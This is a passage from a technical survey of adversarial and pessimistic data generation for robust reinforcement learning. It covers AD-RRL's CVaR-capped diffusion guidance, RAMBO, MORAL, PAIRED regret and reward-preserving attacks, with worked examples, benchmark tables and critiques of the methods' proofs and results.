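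A cap on weights also restricts over-deviation. Trajectories that the model never produces still cannot appear, and rare ones stay fairly rare. If one maze in a hundred is unsolvable, α = 0.2 caps the weights at 5, so unsolvable mazes can make up at most 5 per cent of the reweighted data, whereas with α = 0.01 they could make up all of it. The cap does not separate solvable from unsolvable situations, which attacks that preserve a share of the reward are meant to do. It also limits trajectories only relative to how often the model produces them. If the model wrongly produces an impossible movement in 2 per cent of its trajectories, an adversary with α = 0.2 can raise that to 10 per cent.

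### Steering toward low returns

One way to obtain the worst fifth of trajectories is to generate many and discard the rest. AD-RRL instead changes the denoising steps so that low-return trajectories come out directly. Other researchers had already steered diffusion models toward images of a chosen kind by adding the gradient of a classifier's log probability to each step. Here the classifier would have to give the probability that a trajectory belongs to the worst share α. For a finished trajectory this probability is either 0 or 1, which has no useful gradient, and the threshold is unknown anyway. Foffano and colleagues replace it with the smooth function exp(−c_i Z). The gradient of its logarithm is −c_i times the gradient of the return, so each denoising step becomes

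$$\tau_{i-1}\sim\mathcal{N}\bigl(\mu_\phi(\tau_i,i)-c_i\,\Sigma_i\,g_i,\ \Sigma_i\bigr),\qquad g_i=\nabla_\tau Z(\tau)\Big|_{\tau=\mu_\phi(\tau_i,i)}$$

The gradient requires a formula for the return Z, so a second network learns to estimate Z from noisy trajectories. The shift applies only to the states, and the actions still come from PolyGRAD's procedure. After each shift, the next denoising step moves the trajectory back toward the kind of trajectory the model learned from the recordings. This correction has a similar role to PAADA's distance penalty, but a trajectory may end up far from every individual recording as long as it resembles the recordings in general.

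The smooth function spreads weight beyond the worst fifth. On the ten returns above, weights proportional to exp(−cZ) reach the cap of 5 at c ≈ 0.49, where the lowest return has a weight of 5, the second lowest has only 1.9, and the weighted mean is 3.8. In general, the smooth function's mean cannot be lower than CVaR, because CVaR is the minimum over all permitted weightings. A policy trained on such data therefore faces a milder mixture than its α setting implies.

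How strong should the guidance be? Foffano and colleagues divide the cap equally among the denoising steps, so that each may multiply a trajectory's weight by the N-th root of 1/α. This leads to

$$c_i=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\alpha)}{N\,g_i^{\top}\Sigma_i\,g_i}}$$

They add a second limit that keeps trajectories within a bounded range, and argue that it makes no difference when N is large.

The formula has a consequence that is easy to overlook. In AD-RRL the covariance is a number β_i times the identity matrix, and the length of the shift is then

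$$\lVert c_i\,\Sigma_i\,g_i\rVert=\sqrt{\frac{2\,\beta_i\log(1/\alpha)}{N}}$$

The gradient's magnitude cancels out, so the gradient determines only the direction of each shift. For example, with α = 0.2 and 100 denoising steps, every step shifts the trajectory by 0.18 standard deviations of that step's noise. Nobody has to tune the guidance to the scale of the rewards. But a trajectory whose return hardly depends on the states moves as far as one in which the robot is about to lose its balance, and the direction of the former's shift may be mostly error in the return network.

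### A gap in the proof

Foffano and colleagues state that this choice of c_i keeps every trajectory's weight at or below 1/α. Their appendix assumes normally distributed denoising steps and trajectories within a bounded range. It then considers the ratio between the guided and the unguided probability of a single denoising step:

$$\xi(\tau_i,\tau_{i-1})=\exp\Bigl(-c_i\,D_i^{\top}g_i-\tfrac12\,c_i^2\,g_i^{\top}\Sigma_i\,g_i\Bigr),\qquad D_i=\tau_{i-1}-\mu_\phi(\tau_i,i)$$

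For the bound to hold, this ratio has to stay within the step's share of the cap for every τ_{i−1} that the step might draw. The proof correctly places the largest ratio in the direction opposite to the gradient, but it evaluates the ratio only at the shifted mean. The ratio equals the step's share exactly at that point and keeps rising further out, so it exceeds the share there.

For example, in a single one-dimensional denoising step with α = 0.2, the guidance shifts the mean by 1.79 standard deviations. The ratio is 5 at the shifted mean, as intended, but 30 one standard deviation beyond it. Because a normal distribution is symmetric, half of all guided samples lie beyond the shifted mean and exceed the cap. Dividing the cap among many steps doesn't help. As long as the formula above sets the guidance strength, the product of the ratios exceeds 5 in half of all complete denoising runs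 and 30 in about one in six.

AD-RRL may still respect its cap, because many denoising runs can lead to the same finished trajectory, and the trajectory's weight is an average over all of them, which can be well below the largest ratios. But the cap isn't proved in the appendix, so it is worth testing if you rely on it to keep freak trajectories rare. A simple test is to generate one batch with guidance and one without. If the cap holds with α = 0.2, any class of trajectories should be at most five times as frequent in the guided batch. For example, if 1 per cent of the unguided trajectories have a return below some level, no more than 5 per cent of the guided ones should.

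### Results on five robot tasks

AD-RRL alternates between improving the model and improving the policy:

1. The current policy acts in the real environment (here a simulator), and its trajectories go into a buffer.
2. The diffusion model and the return network train on the buffer.
3. The guided model generates ten-step trajectories that start from real states in the buffer.
4. The policy trains on the generated trajectories with A2C, an actor-critic method without PPO's clipping.

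Unlike PAADA, AD-RRL doesn't mix original and generated data, so real trajectories influence the policy's updates only through the model. The loop lets the model follow the policy, but it can fail if the policy changes too quickly. Rigter and colleagues found that after large updates, PolyGRAD could stop producing the actions the new policy would take, and the policy then collapsed. They reduced the policy's learning rate during training to keep the size of its updates constant.

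Foffano and colleagues trained policies for 1.5 million time steps on five tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker, simulated robots have to run or hop. Reacher is a robot arm, and InvertedPendulum is a pole on a cart. They compared AD-RRL with PolyGRAD, ordinary PPO, its predecessor TRPO and three methods designed for robustness. Of these three, DR-PPO trains with randomly varied physics, M2TD3 trains against the worst physics within a given range, and CPPO adds a CVaR constraint to PPO. The returns with unchanged physics, plus or minus one standard error, were:

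| Task | AD-RRL | PolyGRAD | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,280 ± 14 | 3,347 ± 52 | 3,270 ± 273 (TRPO) |
| HalfCheetah | 4,126 ± 247 | 3,879 ± 626 | 3,117 ± 55 (M2TD3) |
| Walker | 4,358 ± 187 | 3,489 ± 457 | 3,091 ± 268 (TRPO) |
| Reacher | −3.97 ± 0.13 | −4.48 ± 0.13 | −5.17 ± 0.57 (PPO) |
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 (PPO and DR-PPO) |

The comparison with PolyGRAD matters most, because PolyGRAD is nearly the same algorithm without the guidance. Foffano and colleagues reasonably dismiss PolyGRAD's lead on Hopper as within the uncertainty, but AD-RRL's lead on HalfCheetah is just as uncertain. The difference is clearly larger than the noise only on Reacher, and Walker is borderline. The safest conclusion is that training on low-return trajectories did not reduce nominal performance, which is still a good result for worst-case training.

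The main test changed the physics after training. It varied body mass and friction for the three running robots, gravity for Hopper and HalfCheetah, motor strength for Reacher, and gravity and the masses of the cart and pole for InvertedPendulum. AD-RRL matched or exceeded the other methods in most of these tests. On Hopper, it did slightly worse than PolyGRAD under normal physics but better once the physics changed, a trade-off one would expect from CVaR. PPO and TRPO performed surprisingly well, and the methods were close together on Reacher. Some of the other methods were weak even without the changes. M2TD3, for instance, reached a return of only 362 on Hopper under normal physics, so AD-RRL's higher return there is not evidence of robustness.

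AD-RRL also lost performance under extreme changes, most visibly with a very heavy cart in InvertedPendulum. Foffano and colleagues suspect that the guided model generates hard trajectories that are still plausible under the training physics, whereas a cart several times the normal mass moves in ways that are not. If they are right, the protection against over-deviation also causes this loss, because it keeps the data close to what the training environment can produce and so gives the policy little practice for very different environments. A smaller α should extend the range of changes the policy can handle but make the generated data less plausible. Foffano and colleagues do not list α or the number of denoising steps in their hyperparameter tables, and they report no comparison of different values.

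Training AD-RRL took 3 days and 20 hours per task on an A100, a data-centre GPU, compared with 2 days and 14 hours for PolyGRAD and about half an hour on a laptop for PPO. To compensate, Foffano and colleagues gave the methods that learn without a model twice as much experience. AD-RRL was still better or equal on average, but with the extra experience, M2TD3 overtook it on Walker under changed physics. Even with doubled experience, PPO uses a tiny fraction of AD-RRL's computing time. AD-RRL makes sense when time in the real environment is scarce, for example on a physical robot, but Foffano and colleagues have so far tested it only in simulation, where experience is easy to collect.

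### Pessimistic models for fixed datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns only from existing recordings, for instance in healthcare, where trying out actions could be dangerous. A model trained on the recordings can generate additional data, but it will be wrong about actions that the recordings don't cover. The policy tends to find the actions for which the model wrongly predicts a high return, and nobody can correct the error by trying those actions.

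Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, respond by training the model against the policy. Unlike the method of Pinto and colleagues, RAMBO has no separate opponent. The environment model itself learns to lower the policy's return. It minimises

$$\kappa\,V^\pi_\phi-\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\bigl[\log \hat T_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\bigr]$$

where T̂_φ(s′, r | s, a) is the probability the model gives to the next state s′ and the reward r, and V^π_φ is the policy's expected return inside the model. The second term rewards accurate predictions of the recorded transitions. The first makes the model pessimistic, and the weight κ (λ in the original) sets the balance. The gradient of the first term resembles a policy gradient, except that it changes the probabilities of outcomes instead of actions:

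$$\nabla_\phi V^\pi_\phi=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(r+\gamma V^\pi_\phi(s')-Q^\pi_\phi(s,a)\bigr)\,\nabla_\phi\log\hat T_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\Bigr]$$

Suppose the model predicts that a jump is equally likely to lead to a state worth 8 or a state worth 4. Ignoring rewards and discounting, the expected value is 6, so the good landing is 2 better than expected and the bad one 2 worse. Each update makes the bad landing more probable. The accuracy term counteracts this change if the recordings contain many such jumps and half of them went well. Without any such jumps in the recordings, nothing counteracts it, and the model can come to predict that the jump always fails.

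A false disaster like this would be over-deviation in AD-RRL, but it is useful in RAMBO because it discourages the policy from relying on an action for which there is no data. However, the policy also avoids unrecorded actions that would have worked. In theory, if the search covers every model close enough to the best fit on the recordings, then with high probability the real environment is among them, and the policy's return in the worst model is a lower bound on its real return. RAMBO only approximates that search with a fixed weight κ.

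Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. RAMBO averaged 68.9 over 12 datasets from simulated robots, compared with 57.9 without the adversarial training, though the version without it did best on some datasets. For each dataset, they tried three settings in the real environment, including κ = 0, and reported the best result. Choosing a setting without these trials reduced the average to 65.5. RAMBO did badly on AntMaze, where a robot has to walk through a maze. Its scores on six datasets totaled 67, compared with 378 for the best method without a model. Earlier work suggests that policies trained in models are too aggressive there and run into the walls.

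*Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents MORAL, a later method that keeps the models fixed and chooses pessimistically among their predictions. It trains 100 models on the same recordings. At every time step, the policy picks an action, the models predict ten possible next states, and a second player chooses the one with the second-lowest estimated value. That state is added to the training data, and the next step starts from it.

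RAMBO and similar methods require the user to choose a fixed trajectory length, and the best length varies by dataset. MOPO, an older method, did best with 7 models and 5-step trajectories on a HalfCheetah dataset, but with 14 models and 7-step trajectories on a Hopper dataset. MORAL has no fixed length. It continues each trajectory until the robot reaches a terminal state, then replaces that state with a random recorded one. Errors can build up in a long trajectory, so MORAL also restrains the policy by subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the reward for each action. The penalty is half of the largest uncertainty estimate for any single model's prediction.

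Picking the second lowest of ten candidate outcomes is mild for a single time step. If the candidates are independent draws, it makes no outcome more than 3.9 times as likely as before, which would respect a CVaR cap of 5. But MORAL repeats the pick at every time step, so over ten steps the factors can multiply to about 800,000, while CVaR would allow a factor of 5 for all ten steps together. This is tolerable because MORAL's pessimism depends on how much its models' predictions differ. Where the recordings are dense, the 100 models predict nearly the same next state, and the second-lowest candidate hardly differs from the average one.

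Maximum pessimism also did not give the best results. On datasets recorded from expert policies, Cao and colleagues tried the lowest through the fifth-lowest of the ten candidates, and the second-lowest gave the best scores on all three robots. The Hopper score fell from 113.2 to 102.3 with the second-lowest of 15, which is more pessimistic, and to 103.1 with the second-lowest of five, which is less pessimistic. MORAL's main practical advantage is that it uses the same values for every dataset, although Cao and colleagues found those values on this same benchmark.

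Over 15 D4RL datasets, MORAL averaged 86.3. Its closest competitor, with 83.5, was the method from *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022), known as PMDB. Three datasets account for more than three quarters of the difference. On the 12 datasets that both used, MORAL averaged 80.0 and RAMBO 68.9. (Cao and colleagues write that MORAL outperforms RAMBO across all 12, but their own results have RAMBO ahead on three.)

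Cao and colleagues also removed each component of MORAL in turn on the same 12 datasets. Without the second player, the average fell from 80.0 to 32.7. RAMBO without its adversary still scored 57.9, so much of MORAL's drop probably comes from how the rest of it works without a second player, and pessimism does not add 47 points in general. Without the uncertainty penalty, MORAL's average fell to 72.7. That is lower than the 76.7 that PMDB averaged in their own runs, and PMDB already had a second player that picked one of the lowest values from a set of candidates. MORAL's advantage over PMDB therefore seems to depend on the penalty, an idea that MOPO had used before.

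### Needs and costs

| | AD-RRL | RAMBO | MORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 1.5 million time steps in the environment | A fixed dataset | A fixed dataset |
| Models | A diffusion model and a return network, retrained throughout | A group of models, retrained against the policy | 100 models, trained once |
| Limit on pessimism | A cap of 1/α per trajectory, not proven | Accuracy on recorded transitions | Second-lowest of ten candidates |
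| Data for the policy | Generated only | Recorded and generated | Recorded and generated |
| Settings | α and the number of denoising steps | κ and the run length, chosen per dataset | The same for all datasets |
| Training time | 3 days 20 hours on an A100 | Longer than MORAL | Shorter than RAMBO |

Cao and colleagues measured the training times for RAMBO and MORAL on six datasets with the same hardware. Training 100 models takes less time than one might expect because each is a small network that learns once from the recordings, while RAMBO has to keep changing its models as the policy improves.

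All three methods need a model that is accurate where the policy will practise, and their robot tasks make this comparatively easy because a simulated robot's state is a short list of positions and speeds that usually changes smoothly. Foffano and colleagues explicitly assume smooth rewards and transitions, since their guidance follows a gradient of the return. Maze violates this assumption because its return depends on a few wall cells, and small changes to a picture don't gradually turn an open corridor into a closed one. The RAMBO paper describes a plan to extend its method to images by applying the adversary to a compressed version of the state.

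## Recognise generated data that have gone too far

Zhang and Guo use the word "over-deviation" once, in their abstract, where they offer mixup as a remedy. They don't define or measure it. They also tried only one distance penalty and one augmentation degree, so their results can't show at what point altering the data stops being useful and becomes harmful. A definition that fits their usage is that data over-deviate when they differ so much from the original data that training on them makes the policy worse or fails to improve it.

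Generated data can go too far in three ways. A label is wrong if the recorded action or reward no longer fits the altered state. Data are impossible if the environment could not produce that state or sequence. A situation is unsolvable if no policy could succeed in it. A check for one fault can easily miss the others. For instance, a maze with walled-in cheese is unsolvable, but it may look ordinary, and its return of 0 is correct.

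### Wrong labels

PAADA can produce wrong labels because it alters the image but never the recorded action or reward. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens in reinforcement learning. Adversarial training in image classification is a close parallel, since it also copies the original image's label onto the altered one.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that this copying produces wrong labels even when the alterations are slight. Suppose an altered picture of a cat has become a little ambiguous, so that "cat" is right with probability 0.9. If a hundred such pictures all keep the label "cat", about ten labels are wrong. The search alters every image in the training set, so a small ambiguity in each one adds up. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their lower bound on the share of wrong labels is

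$$\frac{h}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{h^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

Here h is the radius within which the search may move an image, and q is the average probability that an original label is right. L is an upper limit on how steeply the true label probabilities change near an image, and σ_m and σ_M are their smallest and largest curvature. The bound grows with h and with the ambiguity of the original data when h is small, but it turns negative and gives no information when h is large. In Maze, the counterpart of an ambiguous image is a fork where left and right are almost equally good. A small alteration can easily make the recorded turn worse than the other, but only slightly worse.

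Dong and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They adversarially altered 5,000 images once, with a radius of 16/255, and then trained a network on them normally. The network overfitted markedly. Training on unaltered images didn't cause this, nor did adding random noise, even with a radius of 80/255. The direction of the change therefore matters more than its size. However, the researchers didn't count wrong labels, and adversarial images may encourage overfitting for other reasons.

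A tight limit on distance does not guarantee a correct label either. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that led human labellers to assign them a different class. Adversarially trained networks, including some with a proof of robustness, still predicted the original class.

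Classifier researchers found a partial remedy before Zhang and Guo named the danger. The usual search takes a fixed number of steps, each of which increases the network's loss ℓ. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, illustrate what can happen with two classes of points. By the sixth to tenth step, the altered points have moved deep into the region of the other class. Training then has to fit two different labels in the same place, which in their words can "kill" it. Their method, friendly adversarial training, looks for a milder example:

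$$\tilde x=\arg\min_{x'}\ \ell(f(x'),y)\quad\text{with}\quad \ell(f(x'),y)-\min_{y'}\ell(f(x'),y')\ge m$$

The method picks the image with the smallest loss among the nearby images that the network f misclassifies by at least a margin m. In practice, the search stops once the network gives a wrong answer, or a few steps later. A more robust network takes more steps to fool, so the examples become harder as training proceeds. Compared with the usual search, the method improved accuracy on ordinary images and kept robustness competitive, with less computation.

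PAADA could use a similar rule and stop once the policy's most probable action differs from the recorded one. For the one-number policy with w = 0.01, this would end the search after one step instead of about 26, with the action's probability at 0.42 instead of almost 0. (The rule works only for good moves. For bad moves the search makes the policy surer of the recorded action, but those states move much less anyway.)

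Stopping early makes wrong labels less likely but doesn't detect them, because the picture may show a different fork before the policy changes its choice. If a simulator can load the altered state, playing the recorded action from there and comparing the returns checks the label directly. A picture altered pixel by pixel has no corresponding game state, so the best available check is probably to show people a sample of altered pictures and ask them which move is right.

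### Impossible data

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, give definitions that are useful here, although they wrote them for attacks on finished policies. A state is valid if some policy can reach it:

$$S^*=\{s\in S:\ d_\pi(s)>0\ \text{for some policy}\ \pi\}$$

where d_π is the distribution of states that π visits. A maze picture with the mouse inside a wall is not valid. Since nobody can list all valid states of a complex game, Sun and colleagues also define a looser category. A state is realistic if its distance to the nearest valid state is below a threshold.

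Even that distance is hard to compute, so they approximate it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. After training on ordinary pictures, it rebuilds similar ones well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error is a warning that a picture is unusual. This check may miss small objects. Adding a second piece of cheese to a large maze changes the pixels less, in total, than slightly and harmlessly darkening the whole picture, so a threshold that allows the darker picture would also allow the extra cheese.

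Sequences need a separate check because two images can each be valid even if one could not follow the other. Sun and colleagues call a state history-aligned if it has a nonzero probability of following the agent's recent observations. PAADA can tolerate trajectories that fail this test, but a policy that learns consequences from generated sequences is far more vulnerable to them.

*RTDiff* (Yang and Wang, 2025) shows how such sequences can harm a policy that learns only from recordings. The problem arises when its generator, a diffusion model with no adversary, produces a step from a familiar state into a region that the recordings don't cover. Suppose the true value of the familiar state is 0.5, but the value function overestimates the unfamiliar next state at 4. With γ = 0.9 and no reward for the step, the estimate for the familiar state becomes 3.6, and the policy learns to move towards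 the unknown region.

In a small test maze, the agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the top-left corner. Entering a dangerous area on the left ends the run with a reward of −10. The recordings contain no complete route and leave a gap in the middle. The diffusion model filled the gap with trajectories that ran through the dangerous area, and an agent trained on them walked into it.

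RTDiff avoids this by generating trajectories backwards from a recorded state, so they lead from unfamiliar states to familiar ones. An overestimate at the start of such a trajectory does little damage, because the agent has no path to it. In a larger maze, 2.7 per cent of the steps in the backward trajectories led from familiar to unfamiliar states, compared with 11.2 per cent for forward trajectories. Yet about half of the backward steps started or ended in an unfamiliar state, compared with 28 per cent of the forward steps. Distance from the recordings is therefore a poor measure of harm unless we also know whether the steps lead towards or away from familiar states.

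RTDiff still limits distance, with a detector that groups the recorded states into clusters Z_m and computes

$$d(s)=\frac{\min_m D_M(s,Z_m)}{\max_{s'\in\text{data}}\ \min_m D_M(s',Z_m)}$$

D_M is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of each cluster. A value above 1 means that the state lies farther out than any recorded one. RTDiff cuts each trajectory before the first state whose distance exceeds a chosen threshold. On six maze and kitchen tasks, this gave larger improvements than any fixed length. Among the fixed lengths, five steps did best on every task, and ten steps did worse than a single step in the three mazes. The uncertainty is large for each task, but the pattern is consistent.

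The detector is not enough by itself. When Yang and Wang added it to forward generation, 18.2 per cent of steps went from familiar to unfamiliar states, a higher share than without it. They don't explain the increase.

An adversarial generator lowers returns, so it should rarely make an unknown region look attractive. In PAADA, however, an outdated return can still do so.

### Unsolvable situations

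Suppose a crash costs 1 point and the other cars block every way out. Every action then leads to a return of −1, and the value function soon learns to expect −1. The advantage of every action is

$$\hat A=-1-(-1)=0$$

As with the walled-in cheese, the policy learns nothing from these trajectories. If 60 of the 100 in a batch are like this, the policy learns from only the other 40.

Unsolvable cases can harm training as well as waste computation. Before the value function has adjusted to them, its estimate may be −0.4, and every action gets an advantage of −0.6. Training then lowers the probability of whichever actions the policy happened to take. These changes cancel out on average but not in a single batch. Many PPO implementations also divide the advantages in a batch by their standard deviation. If nearly the whole batch is unsolvable, this can enlarge errors of 0.01 to the size of a real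 learning signal.

Matters change when failure has different prices. Suppose a successful merge onto a motorway earns 1 point, a crash costs 1, and waiting on the ramp costs 0.2. In ordinary traffic a merge succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so trying is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. If a share u of the training situations is unsolvable and the policy can't tell which, trying is worth

$$0.6\,(1-u)-u=0.6-1.6\,u$$

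This falls below −0.2, the value of waiting, when u exceeds one half. Above that threshold, the best policy for the training data never merges, even though merging is clearly better in ordinary traffic. A policy that can recognise the unsolvable cases would learn to wait only in those cases, which does no harm.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, observed a collapse of this kind in a simulated merge. Their adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove and was trained only to minimise the policy's return. It soon learned to block the main lane before the policy's car could enter, so the policy learned only to hit the end of the ramp. Huang and colleagues also regularly tested the policy without the adversary. After about 20 iterations, its return in these tests fell to the lowest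 possible level and stayed there, because it could no longer merge even when nobody was blocking the lane.

### Plausible situations without an escape

Each movement of the blocking car may be realistic, so a generator can pass every test for impossible data and still produce situations from which a policy learns nothing. A situation can also be impossible in the game but easy to solve, such as a maze with two pieces of cheese.

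*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) treats the plausibility of a scenario separately from whether the collision can be avoided. Its method, STRIVE, alters the movements of other vehicles in eight-second recordings of traffic so that they collide with a car controlled by a planning program. A model trained on real traffic keeps the movements plausible, but several vehicles can still hem in the planner's car so that it cannot avoid a collision.

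STRIVE therefore runs a second search, which holds the other vehicles to their new paths and looks for a path the planner could have taken to avoid the collision. If it finds none, STRIVE discards the scene. The search found an escape in 82.4 per cent of the collision scenes for a planner that replayed a recorded drive, and in 86.8 per cent for one that reacted to traffic. The remaining scenes, though plausible, were of no use for training, as far as the search could tell. Plausibility seems to help. Where both methods caused a collision, the search found an escape for 83.5 per cent of STRIVE's scenes and 73.4 per cent of those from a method without the traffic model.

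The check can miss an escape that exists. It may also find escapes that only a lucky policy could take, because its search uses the other cars' future movements, while a driver has to react to them as they happen.

### From lowest return to regret

A generator can also avoid unsolvable situations through its objective. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied programs that design training environments, for example by choosing where the walls of a maze go. An adversary that minimises the return would wall off the goal, so they replaced the return with regret, the difference between the best possible return in an environment and the return that the policy gets there. Since the best possible return is usually unknown, their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent and uses its return U(π^A) as a stand-in:

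$$\text{regret}=U(\pi^A)-U(\pi^P)$$

U(π^P) is the return of the policy in training. If a maze has no route to the cheese, both agents fail, so the regret is 0 and the adversary gains nothing. The adversary gains when the second agent solves a maze that the policy fails. It gains most from the easiest such maze, because discounting makes the regret larger when the second agent finds the cheese sooner. As the policy learns to solve the easy mazes, the adversary has to design harder ones.

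Dennis and colleagues tested the policies on mazes designed by people. In Labyrinth, PAIRED's policies succeeded in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for policies trained with a return-minimising adversary. In Maze, the rates were 18 and 0 per cent. Policies trained on randomly placed obstacles solved neither. Each rate comes from only 50 trials with five trained policies, so the figures are imprecise, but PAIRED's advantage was large on all the difficult mazes. All three methods did well on simple layouts.

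In another experiment, an adversary could twist the joints of the simulated Hopper robot, and the adversary's strength rose from a tenth of the robot's own to equal it over 300 iterations. An adversary trained to minimise the robot's return then drove that return to zero for the rest of training. With PAIRED, the task remained solvable.

The estimated regret is also 0 even for a solvable maze if neither agent has learned to solve it, so the adversary gets no reward for generating it. PAIRED thus depends on the second agent sometimes outperforming the policy.

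Huang and colleagues generalised the objective. Their adversary maximises

$$-b\,U(\pi^P)+(1-b)\,V^*$$

where V* is the highest return achievable in the environment, which they estimate by training another agent, and b (α in the original) sets the balance. At b = 1 the adversary only minimises the return, and at b = 0.5 it maximises regret. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure −1. At b = 0.6, an unsolvable situation scores 0.2 and one that the policy already solves scores −0.2, so the adversary prefers the unsolvable one. At b = 0.4 the scores are reversed, and at b = 0.5 both are 0. Their experiment with a simulated lunar lander, whose controls responded late, fits this calculation. Policies trained with b at 0.4 or 0.5 were robust to the delays, while 0.6 and 1 made them over-cautious. At b = 0 they were not robust.

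Zhao, Zuo and colleagues (2022) also raise this concern for robot control in *Adversarially Regularized Policy Learning Guided by Trajectory Optimization*. They warn that "over-strong" perturbations can hinder generalisation when neither the policy nor the adversary has an advantage in training. They therefore let the policy anticipate the adversary's next response at each update. This addresses the contest between the two but doesn't test whether a given situation has a solution.

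### Symptoms during training

Checking every generated state takes a lot of work, but a training program can record a few warning signs with very little. It should record them separately for original and generated data, because an average over both can hide a problem in the generated data.

The value function's error should rise when the generator finds a new weakness and fall again as the networks learn, but wrong labels keep it from falling. If two pictures look the same but half the recordings give a return of 8.1 and the other half 0, the best single estimate is 4.05, which is always wrong by 4.05. Advantages should also be read before any rescaling and together with the returns, since they vanish both when a policy always fails and when it always succeeds.

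| Symptom | Likely fault | Harmless explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal return falls and stays low | Any of the three | A temporary cost of harder training | Continue from an earlier copy of the policy without generated data |
| Advantages on generated data shrink towards zero | Unsolvable situations | The policy has mastered the data | See whether returns are low, then search for a run that succeeds |
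| Value error grows on generated data but not on original data | Wrong labels or impossible data | The generator has just found a new weakness | Train longer on the same data, then inspect the cases where the error remains |
| The policy waits, stalls or lets time run out | Unsolvable situations where trying costs more than waiting | Waiting is right in those situations | Test the policy on original levels that it used to solve |

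## Limit the generator so that the task can still be solved

A gust of wind that pushes a walker half a metre sideways is harmless in an open field but fatal on a narrow bridge. If the generator has the same limit everywhere, either the bridge is impossible to cross or the field is too easy. PAADA's distance penalty has this weakness because it penalizes a change of a given size equally in every state. The 1/α cap in AD-RRL limits how common bad trajectories can become, but it doesn't account for whether any policy could have avoided them.

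*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) uses the bridge example to argue for limiting attacks by their consequences instead of their size, so that an attack may be strong as long as a fixed share of the reward stays attainable. Attacks near the bridge have to be weak if every route crosses it, but strong attacks there are useful if a detour reduces the reward only slightly, because they teach the policy to go round.

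### Keep a share of the return attainable

The definition compares three returns for each state s and action a. Q_normal(s, a) is the highest return that any policy can reach after taking action a in state s when nobody interferes. Q_worst(s, a) is the highest return that remains under the most damaging attack within some outer limit. Q_attack(s, a) is the highest return that remains under the attack in question. The attack preserves the share p (α in the original) if, for every state and action,

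$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a)\ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+p\,\bigl(Q_{\text{normal}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\bigr)$$

If the normal return is 10, the worst case is 0 and p = 0.6, a return of 6 must stay attainable. If the worst case is 4, the return that must stay attainable rises to 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6. At p = 0 every attack within the outer limit is allowed, and at p = 1 only attacks that don't lower the return of an adapted policy are allowed.

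The best policy could earn 6 once it has adapted to the attack. The policy in training may earn only 1 at first, so it can still gain 5 by learning.

The definition limits the total damage along a route because returns include all later rewards. Suppose a walker needs ten steps to cross a bridge, and reaching the far side is worth 10 and falling is worth 0, with no discounting. If the attacker knocks the walker off with the same probability at each step, that probability can be at most about 5 per cent, since 10 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 6. Schott and colleagues stress that a blend of the normal and the worst-case environment would not limit the total damage in this way. If each step independently has a 60 per cent chance of normal conditions and otherwise brings certain disaster, the expected return is 10 × 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.06.

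### When the best route stays the same

Which route is best under attack depends on the outer limit as well as on p. Suppose the bridge is worth 10 and a detour 8. A small set of permitted attacks can ruin the bridge but reduces the detour only to 6. A large set can reduce both to 0. With p = 0.6, the definition guarantees these returns:

| Route | Normal return | Worst case, small set | Guaranteed return | Worst case, large set | Guaranteed return |
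|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Detour | 8 | 6 | 7.2 | 0 | 4.8 |

If the attacker reduces each return to its guaranteed level, the detour is better with the small set of attacks, and the bridge is better with the large one. The large set shrinks every return by the same factor, so the order of the options and the best policy don't change. This is surprising, because one would expect a wider choice of attacks to make a policy more cautious.

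Schott and colleagues prove a general version for attack sets large enough to destroy all reward in every state. They argue that the attacked task has the same values as the original task with smaller rewards. This assumes that some permitted attack produces all these values at once, although an attack on movements or observations does not change the rewards. In practice, the result means that a policy trained with a large attack set can learn to recover from disturbances on its usual route, but training does not favor a safer route.

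For smaller attack sets, they show that a safer option becomes better when its advantage in the worst case exceeds p/(1 − p) times its disadvantage in normal conditions, as long as the attacks bring returns close to the guaranteed levels. In the example, the detour's return is 2 lower than the bridge's in normal conditions and 6 higher in the worst case. The detour is better at p = 0.6, where its worst-case advantage only has to exceed 1.5 × 2 = 3, but the bridge is better at p = 0.8, where the threshold rises to 4 × 2 = 8. A user who wants cautious behaviour therefore has to choose both p and the outer limit with care.

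A small grid world with known rules illustrates the benefit. Its cells include a goal worth 1 and several traps worth −1, and the attacker distorts the agent's movements. Ordinary worst-case planning became so cautious that the agent avoided the path to the goal. With p = 0.3 the agent reached it. (The description of the algorithm lowers the attack strength both when an attack is too strong and when it is not. Anyone who reimplements it should presumably raise the strength in the latter case.)

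### Choose a direction, then a strength

Outside small grid worlds, nobody can compute the best policy under every attack. Schott and colleagues simplify the problem by splitting each attack into a direction A and a strength k (they write it η). For an attack on the observation x, this gives

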